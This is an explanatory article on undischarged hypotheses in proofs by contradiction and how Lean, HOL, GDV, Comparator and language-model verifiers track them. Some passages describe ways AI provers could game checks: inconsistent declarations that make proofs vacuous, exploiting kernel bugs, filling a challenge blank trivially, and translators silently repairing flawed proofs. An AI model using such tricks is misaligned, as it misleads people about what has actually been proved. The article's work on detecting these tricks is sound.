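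Starting with a contradiction can also make a proof easier to find. The Scientific American article says it is hard to see how anyone would discover these proofs otherwise, and recommends the method to students who are stuck. One reader of Lipton's post suggested trying to convert a finished proof into a direct one, since the attempt may reveal a flaw. This seems a sensible compromise, although the conversion can be difficult and may not work for some proofs.

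### Questions to ask of a proof by contradiction

If a proof has to stay in its original form, four questions cover most of the errors above:

1. Which hypotheses are open when the contradiction appears? The list should include conditions tucked into a longer supposition, such as "in lowest terms", and any lemma that the writer has not proved.
2. Which of them does the contradiction use? If it doesn't use the supposition that the writer wants to refute, the other hypotheses and lemmas already contradict each other, and the proof says nothing about that supposition.
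3. Which one does the writer discharge? The others must remain as conditions on the conclusion unless the writer has a separate reason to remove them.
4. Does the argument still "work" if a known truth replaces the hypothesis?

Replacing "√2 is rational" with "√4 is rational" applies the last question to the √2 proof. Since √4 is rational, a sound argument must fail somewhere after the replacement, and this one fails at line 4, because 4 is not prime. If the writer left out "since 2 is prime", the replacement shows that the step needs a reason.

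Setting n = 3 in the proof about odd squares turns line 1 into "3 is even", which is false, and line 2 into "9 is odd", which is true. The contradiction still appears, but now it is obvious that the hypothesis in line 1 caused it.

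## How formal proof checkers keep track of hypotheses

A formal proof checker is a program that verifies proofs written in a precise logical language. It tracks the context of each step, which is the list of hypotheses in force there, so it can catch undischarged hypotheses while examining only one inference at a time.

### Theorems in HOL

HOL is a family of proof systems that use higher-order logic. In HOL, a theorem is a piece of data with two parts, a conclusion and a list of hypotheses. The rules of inference are functions that take existing theorems and return a new one. These functions are in a small part of the program called the kernel, and no other code can create or alter a theorem. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) explains that Robin Milner designed the programming language ML to make this protection possible. Code that searches for proofs, or an AI model that writes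 them, can therefore make mistakes, but if the kernel is correct, the worst outcome is that it doesn't find a proof.

Four of the rules show how hypotheses enter and leave the list. Γ and Δ (delta) are contexts.

| Rule | What it takes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| ASSUME | any statement A | A ⊢ A |
| MP | Γ ⊢ A → B and Δ ⊢ A | Γ, Δ ⊢ B |
| DISCH | a statement A and Γ ⊢ B | Γ without A ⊢ A → B |
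| GEN | a variable n and Γ ⊢ A(n) | Γ ⊢ for every n, A(n), or an error if n occurs in Γ |

The faulty proof that 8 divides n² − 1 for every integer n starts with ASSUME, which gives "n is odd ⊢ n is odd". Algebra then leads to "n is odd ⊢ 8 divides n² − 1". When the writer tries to extend this to every n with GEN, the kernel returns an error because n occurs in the hypothesis.

### The local context in Lean

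In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The hypothesis A is the function's input. Like a local variable in a computer program, it can be used anywhere inside the function but not outside it. When Lean's kernel checks a finished proof, it adds each input to the local context when it enters a function and removes it when it leaves.

People usually write Lean proofs backwards from the goal. For the claim about n² − 1, the writer starts with an integer n in the context and this goal:

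n : ℤ ⊢ 8 ∣ n² − 1

Here "n : ℤ" means that n is an integer, and "∣" means "divides". The faulty proof continues by writing n as 2k + 1. That requires a proof that n is odd, and the context contains none. The writer can split the goal into two cases, where h is the name of the new hypothesis:

n : ℤ, h : n is odd ⊢ 8 ∣ n² − 1

n : ℤ, h : n is even ⊢ 8 ∣ n² − 1

The algebra proves the odd case. The even case is false, so the writer can't prove it, and Lean doesn't accept the theorem while a goal remains. If the writer added "n is odd" to the theorem's statement, Lean would accept the proof, and a reader would have to notice that the theorem had changed.

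### GDV's two passes

Automated theorem provers search for proofs without human help. They typically output a list of formulas, each linked to the "parents" from which the prover derived it. The fastest provers are too complicated to prove correct, so Sutcliffe, Denney and Fischer, in *Practical Proof Checking for Program Certification*, check the provers' output instead. Their verifier, GDV, makes two passes.

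In the semantic pass, GDV checks each step independently, using a second, trusted prover to show that the step's formula follows from its parents. This is much easier than finding the original proof, which in one case had more than 8,000 steps. GDV also uses the trusted prover to derive the proof's starting formulas from the problem. If they don't follow from it, the original prover may have solved a different problem.

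The structural pass checks only how the formulas are connected. It confirms that every parent exists and that no formula depends on itself. If the prover has split "L or R" into two cases, GDV checks that the prover finished both and that neither case uses anything derived from the other's assumption.

A later version also tracks assumptions, according to *Verification with GDV*, slides from TPTP, a project that maintains test problems for automated provers. Each formula inherits its parents' assumptions unless the step discharges them, and the proof must eventually discharge every assumption. When a step discharges an assumption, the semantic pass attaches that assumption to the parents as a condition. For example, if a step concludes ¬A from a contradiction, the trusted prover receives "if A, then a contradiction" as the premise. If it received only the contradiction, it would accept any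 conclusion.

Each pass misses errors that the other catches:

| Error | Semantic pass | Structural pass |
|---|---|---|
| A formula does not follow from its parents | catches it | misses it |
| The proof starts from a formula that the problem does not support | catches it | misses it |
| Two formulas each depend on the other | misses it | catches it |
| One case uses a result from the other | misses it | catches it |
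| A hypothesis is still open at the end | misses it | catches it |

Sutcliffe and his colleagues tried GDV on 131 proofs about the safety of aerospace software, before it had checks for assumptions. It verified 129 of them, most in under 30 seconds. But for proofs from SPASS, one of the two provers, it could not check where the proofs started, and for the larger ones it also skipped checking that cases were independent because that took too much computation. In those larger proofs, GDV could have missed a result from one case being wrongly used in another.

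GDV can also test whether a step's parents contradict each other by searching for an example in which all of them are true. The search doesn't always succeed, and contradictory parents aren't a mistake if they come from a supposition that the prover is trying to refute.

### Placeholders and added axioms

A Lean proof that passes the kernel establishes its formal statement, given the definitions and axioms it uses. The statement, definitions and axioms still need checking.

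Lean lets a writer put "sorry" where a proof is missing. This is convenient during a long project, but a theorem that relies on an unfinished one gets the same double check mark as a finished theorem. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, the command "#print axioms" exposes the gap by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, including through other theorems. A finished proof should use at most three, called propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound, which are standard in Lean's logic. If "sorryAx" is in the list, a proof is still missing, and an unfamiliar name usually means that someone has added an axiom. An added axiom works like a hypothesis that the writer never discharges, but it doesn't appear in the context, so a reader needs to check the list of axioms as well.

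In April 2025, a Lean user noticed that some of the published proofs by the AI model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved nothing. They had triggered a bug in an old version of Lean that could insert "sorry" without a warning when a search command failed. Rute (2025) points out in *What are all the checks in Mathlib* that the faulty proofs could pass an ordinary build and even a tool that replays stored proofs through the kernel. Lean had not stored these theorems, so the tool never checked them. Printing the axioms would have revealed the problem. Rute thought that only a few examples were affected and that most of DeepSeek's results still held.

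### Extra and contradictory hypotheses

The list of axioms doesn't include the hypotheses in the theorem's statement. If the writer adds "n is odd" to the claim about n² − 1, the list looks the same as it would for a complete proof.

Lean also lets writers declare hypotheses earlier in a file and attach them to later theorems, so a theorem's hypotheses may not appear next to it. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, warns that an AI model could make a worthless proof look convincing by placing inconsistent declarations before the theorem. For example, if a file declares a natural number n with n < 0, any theorem with that hypothesis is vacuously true, including "8 divides n² − 1", because no such number exists.

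Finding one example that satisfies all the hypotheses shows that a theorem isn't vacuous. A reader can also use a prover to search for a contradiction among the hypotheses, but failing to find one is weaker evidence.

### Bugs in the kernel

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, written with AI assistance and with no placeholders for missing steps. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel that let the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows. The developers posted a fix an hour after someone reported the bug, as de Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

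The false proof had also passed a week-old version of Nanoda, an independently written kernel, which had a different bug. De Moura concludes that independent kernels are still useful, since the proof could pass both kernels only because each had a bug. Paulson is less impressed and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that the main kernel had missed. But Nanoda's developer had already fixed its bug, so an up-to-date copy would probably have caught this error.

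The incident raised the concern that AI models might look for bugs in the kernel instead of writing real proofs. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen a model do this without being asked.

### When the statement is not the theorem

A correct proof of the wrong statement is harder to detect, because no checker will find anything wrong with the proof. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret such proofs, gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would come to light when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak may instead make the proof easier and go unnoticed.

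In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

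Smaller projects have the same problem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but thirteen statements on the site's web pages were stronger than what the files prove.

A formal proof may not follow the written argument, even if it proves the right theorem. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT for a Lean version of a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The faulty proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. ChatGPT found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean therefore confirmed that the theorem is true, using a different proof from the faulty one ChatGPT was given.

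Bastounis and his colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean lemma needs five and is therefore weaker. They do not claim that the paper's lemma is false. The Lean proof establishes the main theorem, but not every intermediate result in the paper.

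Some statements are also too long to check easily. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena Project had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. A mistake in one of these definitions could change what the theorem means without making the proof invalid.

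### Comparing a proof with a trusted statement

A safer approach is to have a trusted person write the statement separately. Comparator is a Lean tool that takes two files. The challenge file contains the trusted statement with "sorry" in place of a proof, and the solution file contains the same theorem with a proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, a page in Lean's package index, the tool checks that:

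- the two statements match, including all the definitions they use
- the proof uses only permitted axioms
- the kernel accepts the proof

If a solution adds "n is odd" to the theorem, the theorem no longer matches the original statement and Comparator rejects it. Comparator also runs the submitted code in a sandbox, because Lean code can do arbitrary things on the computer that builds it. The Lean Language Reference recommends Comparator for any proof that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs nobody has reviewed.

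Comparator cannot check whether the challenge file states the intended theorem. If the stated hypotheses contradict each other, a vacuous proof will pass. A challenge that leaves a blank for the solver to fill in creates another loophole. Suppose the task is to prove "the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if X", and the solver is meant to replace X with "true" or "false". The solver can instead replace X with the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator accepts this, so someone has to inspect the answer.

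### The checks on the Riemann hypothesis proof

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely related to how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Alpöge wrote that he and Claude had formalized the arguments "without assumptions". To confirm this, others had to check that the proof used no added axioms and that its statement contained no extra hypotheses.

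The statement is short and comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. It says that a complex number s has real part 1/2 if it meets three conditions:

- ζ(s) = 0, where ζ is the zeta function.
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n.
- s is not 1.

All three conditions belong in the theorem. The condition on −2(n + 1) excludes the already understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, which also caused the problem in the Fermat example. The last condition excludes the one point where the zeta function is undefined, because Lean has to give the function some value there. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described this formal statement before the proof existed, so nobody wrote it to suit Alpöge's argument.

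*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct a day after the release. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools, Comparator and con-leche, had confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement, and several kernels had accepted the proof.

Con-leche is also a kernel, and it comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory is inconsistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A bug in Lean's compiler could still break that guarantee, so there is a second version, con-ron, written in Rust.

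Sutherland (2026) lists his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof depends only on the three standard axioms. The Mathlib files he used were identical to the official ones, which rules out a tampered definition. Con-leche checked about 1.47 million declarations in just over three minutes, using 64 threads. The older version that came with Lean could not check the proof because it did not support one of the definitions. Another kernel reached its step limit on five files but accepted them after he raised the limit.

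Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the compilation, the axiom check and the replay on separate computers and found no errors. He also checked a shorter proof of the same theorems, which others had posted on 25 November. That proof is about 76,000 lines long, and all six kernels accepted it.

Alpöge's release also extends the result to a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions. The statements for this family were written for the release, so readers could not rely on Mathlib's earlier review. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests these statements by removing one condition at a time. Two of them require the real part of s to be strictly greater than 0, and they would be false without that condition because some Dirichlet L-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0.

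The proof also shows how a checker can verify part of an argument before the rest. Much of the difficulty is in one estimate about prime numbers. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how kernels separately checked that this estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, with the estimate as an explicit hypothesis. The complete proof also proves the estimate, which discharges it as a hypothesis.

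The Lean theorem has no open hypotheses, but the written explanation still does. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with the help of AI models, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen numbered hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

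## Rewriting a proof as self-contained modules

A kernel can track hypotheses only in a formal proof, and mathematicians still write most proofs in ordinary language. A language model can do some of this tracking by rewriting such a proof in parts, each with its assumptions stated. In May 2026, Barkallah and colleagues at Stanford published a method for doing this. They call the format Pseudo-Formalization and the checking procedure Block Verification.

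### Modules and what they inherit

A proof in this format is a list of modules. Each module has three parts, all in ordinary language:

vᵢ = (Pᵢ, cᵢ, πᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the conclusion of the i-th module and πᵢ is its proof. Pᵢ lists the conditions and definitions under which the conclusion holds. Barkallah and colleagues call these the module's premises, but most of them are hypotheses.

Two graphs connect the modules. The dependency graph has an arrow from one module to another if the first module's proof uses the second's conclusion. This graph must not contain a loop, which rules out circular arguments.

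The other graph records which modules inherit hypotheses. After a sentence such as "In this section, let S be a vector space", every lemma in the section can use S without introducing it again. Each module inherits directly from at most one other, so the graph is a forest and no module can pick up two conflicting settings. A proof can use its module's own hypotheses and those of every module above it in the forest. This combined list is the context Γ.

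The edges of the two graphs often point in opposite directions. A lemma inherits its setting from the proposition it helps to prove, while the proposition's proof uses the lemma's conclusion.

### How the odd-number proof fails

Here is the faulty proof that 8 divides n² − 1 for every integer n, rewritten as two modules:

| Module | Hypotheses | Conclusion | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | n is an integer | 8 divides n² − 1 | use the lemma |
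| Lemma | those of the theorem, and n is odd | 8 divides n² − 1 | n = 2k + 1, so n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1), and k(k + 1) is even |

The conclusions are identical, so a verifier that compared only conclusions would accept the theorem. Block Verification also requires any proof that uses another module's conclusion to show first that the module's hypotheses hold. The theorem's proof must therefore show that n is odd, but n is assumed only to be an integer, so the theorem fails verification.

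In sequents, let Γ be the hypotheses of the module that uses the result, and let P and c be the hypotheses and conclusion of the module it uses. The rule is:

If P ⊢ c, and Γ ⊢ A for every A in P, then Γ ⊢ c.

The same rule makes some errors in proofs by contradiction easier to see. The earlier proof that no integer has an odd square would become a lemma with the hypotheses "n is even" and "n² is odd", and the conclusion "contradiction". To refute "n² is odd" with this lemma, the writer first has to show that n is even, which is impossible for an arbitrary n.

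The verifier can enforce the duty only if it has the hypotheses of the results that a module uses. The first version of the paper's formal definition supplied only the conclusions of those results, although the method already supplied the hypotheses too. The current definition includes the hypotheses.

The verifier also receives the statements above the module in the forest, which usually include the theorem. Its instructions label these statements as unverified and prohibit using them as facts. Otherwise the verifier could accept a lemma because the lemma follows from the theorem.

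Barkallah and colleagues prove that the amount of text in each check need not grow with the length of the proof. Suppose each part of a module has at most L characters and no module has more than D others above it in the forest. A module can then use at most L results, since naming one takes at least one character, so the verifier reads at most on the order of L(L + D + 1) characters per check. But with L = 1,000 and D = 2, this bound is about a million characters, longer than almost any proof. In practice, the checks are short because each module uses only a few results. The theorem also does not cover how often the verifier judges a module correctly.

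### From a written proof to a verdict

The full method has four stages, each of which uses an ordinary language model without special training:

1. The model rewrites the proof as modules, with instructions not to repair it.
2. In a separate call for each module, the model judges whether the module's proof works, assuming that the results it uses are correct.
3. A final reviewer, which Barkallah and colleagues call the calibrator, compares the reported errors with the original proof and decides which are real.
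4. The first three stages run several times, and an error found in any run counts.

Pooling the runs in this way can only add reported errors. More runs therefore catch more mistakes but also raise more false alarms.

As well as filtering, the final reviewer in the competition experiments read the whole original solution, gave a verdict on every step, and could report errors that the module checks had missed. So the method is not purely local, and its results are partly due to the reviewer.

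### Three tests

The first test used *Hard2Verify*, the set of 200 AI-written competition solutions with a label on every step. The baseline judged all the steps of a solution in one call. Both methods used GPT-5.4 mini. With eight runs pooled, both caught about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method wrongly flagged about 40% fewer steps per solution. Its advantage was less clear in classifying whole solutions, where it caught more of the flawed ones but its precision wasn't consistently higher.

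For the second test, Barkallah and colleagues looked for mathematics papers from the first seven months of 2025 whose authors had posted a correction to a lemma, theorem or proposition. They gave the verifiers the uncorrected versions. In one paper, the author had overlooked one of the two equations that define a set, and no longer knew whether the main result was true.

In this test of 100 papers, the modular method did better than the baseline but still missed about 40% of the known errors after eight runs. (In an earlier version with 35 of the papers, both methods missed about half.) Both methods also reported several errors per paper that matched no correction. Some of these may be real mistakes that the authors never noticed or announced, so the measured precision is a lower bound. However, a report counted as a success if it named the right place in the paper, even if its reason was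 wrong.

The third test used 16 research proofs in which expert referees had identified the errors. The proofs were attempts at problems from First Proof, a challenge that mathematicians set for AI systems in 2026. Both methods used GPT-5.5 with web search. In both, the model had to look up the exact statement of every outside theorem a proof cited and confirm its hypotheses one at a time. In a single run, the modular method found 66% of the errors and the baseline found 54%.

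A language model decided whether each reported error matched one that the referees had found. Barkallah and colleagues reviewed eight of the matches credited to the modular method and disagreed with two. If a quarter of all the modular method's matches were wrong, its recall would be about 50%. The baseline's score might fall too, but nobody reviewed its matches. The 12-point gap is encouraging but uncertain, because the test included only 16 proofs.

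Rewriting and checking also cost more. On *Hard2Verify*, one run of the modular method cost about 17 cents per solution, compared with 2 cents for the baseline. On the arXiv papers, the modular method cost about 97 cents and the baseline about 9. For the same money, a user could run the baseline about nine or ten times. Barkallah and colleagues argue that extra runs don't close the gap, because they also add false alarms.

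### Steps alone, steps in context and modules

To find out where the improvement came from, Barkallah and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method and repeated the *Hard2Verify* test:

| Version | What the model judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Step alone | one step, with only the problem in view | the worst version: with four runs, precision 0.73 and recall 0.61 |
| Step in context | one step, with the whole solution in view | fewer false alarms than the baseline, but it needs six runs to match the recall of one baseline run |
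| Modules without separate checks | the whole rewritten proof at once | better than the baseline, worse than the full method |
| Modules without the final review | one module at a time; the errors found then count as real | worse than the baseline |
| Full method | one module at a time, then a final review | the best version |

(The paper gives the scores for the first version as ".730/.610", presumably in the order precision, recall.)

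The number of calls doesn't explain the advantage of modules. The solutions had 9.3 steps and 9.9 modules on average, so judging each step separately took almost as many calls as judging each module. The step-in-context version needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, compared with one for the baseline.

The comparison doesn't establish that modules are better units than steps. The step versions apparently had no final review, and without this review the module checks did worse than the baseline. A fair comparison would give both the same reviewer. Part of the drop may also come from the *Hard2Verify* labels, which count inherited errors as wrong, because nothing reliably marks those errors without the reviewer.

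The other gap is that the step-alone version withheld each step's premises as well as its context, whereas PARC and Natural Program do show the premises. Nobody tested the most informative alternative, a single step with its premises and all its open hypotheses. The poor result for isolated steps therefore shows that a verifier needs more than the step and the problem, but it doesn't show how much more.

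### Writing each step out in full

In June 2026, Yifeng Sun proposed a method that keeps the step as the unit but makes the verifier write down everything the step depends on. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, an AI agent tries to expand each step into a more detailed argument with the same conclusion and the same route. If it can't, the step may have a gap. The agent sorts what it uses into three groups:

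- The local context Γᵢ contains statements from the proof itself, including hypotheses, that are still in force.
- The outside knowledge Σᵢ contains substantial results from the literature or from the shared knowledge of the field. Each needs a proof or a precise source.
- The background theory Tᵢ contains routine facts, such as the rules of algebra.

A step with conclusion aᵢ is valid if everything in the three groups is acceptable and:

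Γᵢ, Σᵢ, Tᵢ ⊢ aᵢ

For example, one step in the proof that √2 is irrational goes from "a² is even" to "a is even". The local context is that a is an integer and a² is even. The only outside knowledge the step needs is that an integer with an even square is even.

Hypotheses in the local context, and any lemmas that depend on them, can be used only within their case, as in Jaśkowski's boxes. But the agent has to work out from the prose where each case ends.

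Sun's Γᵢ is also shorter than the context in a sequent, because it includes only what the step needs directly. In the √2 example, it omits the supposition that √2 is rational, although every number in the step depends on it. The conditions for accepting a proof don't include a separate check that every hypothesis has been discharged. The agent might notice an undischarged hypothesis while expanding a step, but the format doesn't require it to look for one.

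Each step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" when the agent has completed the argument and found support for every outside result. It becomes "flawed" only if the agent can point to a specific problem, such as a false statement or an invalid inference. The agent must then investigate its own objection before rejecting the proof. The proof also fails if five rounds in a row bring no progress. It passes if every step is verified.

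### What 21 proofs can support

Sun tested the method on 21 proofs of First Proof problems, of which experts considered 11 valid and 10 invalid. To succeed on an invalid proof, a verifier had to reject it and identify a faulty step. All the methods in this table used versions of GPT-5.4, and the figures are averages over three trials:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
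|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, GPT-5.4 | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Whole proof, Codex | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Strict step-level method | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The strict method rejected all 10 invalid proofs, while the whole-proof baselines rejected about 8. But the sentence-by-sentence version, which examined small steps without sorting their dependencies, had the same total score as the strict method, because it accepted one more valid proof and missed one more invalid one. Sun nevertheless calls the constraints "indispensable". *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*, the conference version, says in its abstract only that the ablation "suggests" this.

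Ten invalid proofs are too few to establish a low error rate. A verifier that missed a quarter of all invalid proofs would still reject all ten about 6% of the time. The proofs aren't independent either, since several are attempts at the same problem.

All three baselines accepted one invalid proof. It assumes that a certain kind of manifold exists and calculates one of its invariants in two ways, getting 0 one way and 1 or −1 the other. The 0 comes from a false rule about covering spaces, so the contradiction does not rule out such a manifold.

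Sun then isolated the faulty argument, added a missing condition, and ran the agent on it ten times. The agent rejected the proof nine times, but it objected that the false rule contradicted the local context, which is a poor reason inside a proof by contradiction. It reached the right verdict and identified the right step, but it might reject a correct proof for the same reason.

Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when asked to find "any flaws or nontrivial gaps" in the whole proof. Sun suspects that the model had seen discussions of these public problems during training. That's plausible, but the test can't rule out that a better prompt for the whole proof works just as well as rewriting it into modules. The 21 proofs do support the narrower claim that writing a step out in detail can expose an error that the same model accepts on a quicker reading.

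### When the translator repairs the proof

Both methods check a model's rewrite of the original proof. If the model corrects a mistake while rewriting, the verifier will examine a better proof than the one it was supposed to judge.

Measurements from translation into Lean suggest that the meaning of incorrect steps is changed more often than that of correct ones, and those changes do the most harm. Experts who reviewed *LeanSide* found that it had changed the meaning of 18 out of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 out of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as omitting a transpose so that two matrices no longer had compatible sizes. Lean could not process the statement with the slip in it, so the system fixed it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. A rewrite in ordinary language doesn't have to compile, so it avoids this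 problem, but models also change arguments that need no repair. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to put a correct proof about a matrix into Lean, it returned a valid proof that used a different argument.

Whether the module check catches a translator's change depends on where the change is. If the translator drops "n is odd" from the lemma in the odd-number proof, the lemma's proof writes n as 2k + 1 without justification, so the check should still catch the error. If the translator instead adds "n is odd" to the theorem's hypotheses, every module passes, and only a comparison with the original problem reveals the change.

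The hardest case is an incomplete proof of a true statement. For example, a proof that n² + n is always even might cover only odd n. If the translator supplies the even case, every module is correct and the theorem matches the problem. Someone has to compare the rewrite with the original proof to find out that the writer omitted that case.

*FaithformBench* (2026) tests for this kind of change by translating single reasoning steps into sequents. A valid step must remain valid in translation, and an invalid step must keep its error. A prover can test the first condition by trying to prove the translated statement or its negation. Passing this test doesn't guarantee a faithful translation, since a statement can change its meaning and stay valid.

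Smaller units are easier to compare with the original proof. *ProofFlow* (2025) turns a written proof into a series of Lean lemmas with explicit dependencies, because a single Lean command can otherwise cover several steps and hide how the writer got from one to the next. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) similarly splits proofs from Euclid's *Elements* into segments. The aim is to make any gap in the original show up at a particular place, where proof automation can't fill it unnoticed.

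### Comparing the rewrite with the original

Barkallah and colleagues try to prevent such changes with a faithfulness loop. In the competition experiments, a model compares each module with the original proof and looks for stronger or weaker claims, missing or added arguments, and hypotheses that the rewrite has dropped, added or wrongly inherited. It must not consider whether the mathematics is correct. If it finds a discrepancy, the rewriter tries again, up to three attempts in total. If discrepancies remain after the last attempt, the method continues with the faulty rewrite.

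The First Proof experiment added a check of the whole rewrite, since comparing modules one at a time can miss something that no module contains. It also used stricter instructions. If the original only asserts a step, the rewriter must leave that step's proof as "None" and not invent a reason.

The loop accounts for about a quarter of the method's cost on *Hard2Verify*. Its checks processed 58 million input tokens, more than twice as many as the module checks, because each comparison includes the whole original proof. Performance fell only slightly without the loop. Perhaps the first rewrites were mostly faithful, or the final reviewer corrected many of their errors, since it is also given the original proof.

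The reviewer can't do this equally well in every experiment. In the competition test, it could add errors that the module checks had missed, including any that the rewriter had repaired. In the First Proof test, it could only confirm or reject errors that the module checks had found, and to reject one it had to quote the passage of the original proof that supplied the missing reasoning. This setup protects well against false alarms that the rewrite creates, but gives no protection against silent repairs, because they produce no alarm to review.

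### Conventions that nobody states

A strict verifier can also reject a proof because it leaves unstated something that readers in the field take for granted. All three valid proofs that Sun's agent failed to accept had this problem. One was about subgroups of certain Lie groups, which specialists assume to be linear (representable by matrices). The general definition doesn't guarantee this, so the agent would not add the condition. The agent verified the proof after Sun supplied the condition and a sketch of the reference solution.

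The other two were proofs for the same problem about a positive semi-definite matrix. Both divide by the matrix's diagonal entries, which can be zero. Specialists know that these entries are positive in the usual applications, but the condition is missing from the problem. Whether these are false alarms is debatable. An expert who knows the convention will find the objection pedantic, but someone who wants to use the theorem more widely needs to know about the condition.

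Conventions also make it hard to define a faithful translation. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The Lean translation must state that the set is nonempty, because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum. The paper classes a translation without this condition as an error of omission, but the original sentence doesn't contain the condition either. A translator that follows the instruction to add nothing would produce a false theorem, and one that adds the condition makes a change that a faithfulness check is supposed to report.

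### Checking that the theorem is the problem

Even a faithful rewrite in which every module passes may prove less than the problem requires, for example if the writer openly restricts the theorem to odd n.

For the First Proof experiment, Barkallah and colleagues therefore have a model compare the theorem with the original problem in a separate check. The model must reject the proof if it adds a hypothesis, reaches a weaker conclusion, covers only some of the cases or answers a different question. It assumes that the supporting results are true and considers only whether the writer has proved what the problem asked for. The baseline had the same check, so the check doesn't explain the difference in scores.

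In the modular version, however, the model reads the theorem as the rewriter stated it. If the writer restricted the theorem to odd n and the rewriter dropped the restriction, the theorem would match the problem and pass. Only the module checks could then catch the error, at the point where the theorem's proof uses a lemma that holds only for odd n.

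## Reading the whole solution and combining it with step checks

Splitting a proof into steps or modules makes each judgement easier, but some defects do not lie in any single part. To find them, a verifier has to read the problem and the complete argument together. A verifier reading this way has all the information, but often misses an obvious mistake in the middle of a page.

### Defects that no single part contains

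| Defect | Example | Why the parts look right |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted case | A proof that 3 divides n³ − n for every integer n covers only n = 3k and n = 3k + 1 | both cases are correct |
| Drifting definition | One section counts 6 among the divisors of 6, and a later section doesn't | each section is correct under its own meaning |
| Conditional claim used as unconditional | Section 2 proves "if Lemma A holds, the sequence is bounded", and section 4 begins "since the sequence is bounded" | section 2 is valid, and section 4 cites an earlier result |
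| Wrong target | The problem asks for the smallest number of colours that works, and the proof shows that four are enough | every line supports the claim about four |

In *STELLAR COLOSSEUM*, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) add a reading of the whole document after the system has reviewed each section, to catch defects like these.

A structural check could find two of the four. It would require a premise that the cases cover every integer, and it would keep "Lemma A holds" as an open assumption from section 2 onwards. But a record of citations can't show that "divisor" has changed its meaning, or that "four are enough" doesn't answer a question about the smallest number. Finding either of these requires someone to understand two passages and compare them.

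Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, build this difference into their instructions for a model that looks for errors. For a localized error, the model has to quote the faulty passage. A holistic error may have no passage to quote, so the model gives the location as "whole solution" and compares what the question asks with what the solution proves. If two statements contradict each other, it quotes both. It may report that the whole answer is incomplete only when its focus is the entire solution, because almost any excerpt looks incomplete. Nie and colleagues don't report how many errors of each kind they found, so we can't tell from their results what share of flawed proofs step checks can't catch.

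### Why a complete reading overlooks local slips

A reader of a whole proof has to find the error as well as judge it. In the addition puzzles of Fang and colleagues, a model missed most of the errors when given ten sums at once but found nearly all of them when given one sum at a time. Proofs probably add another difficulty, since a reader who knows where the argument is going may accept a step because it leads there.

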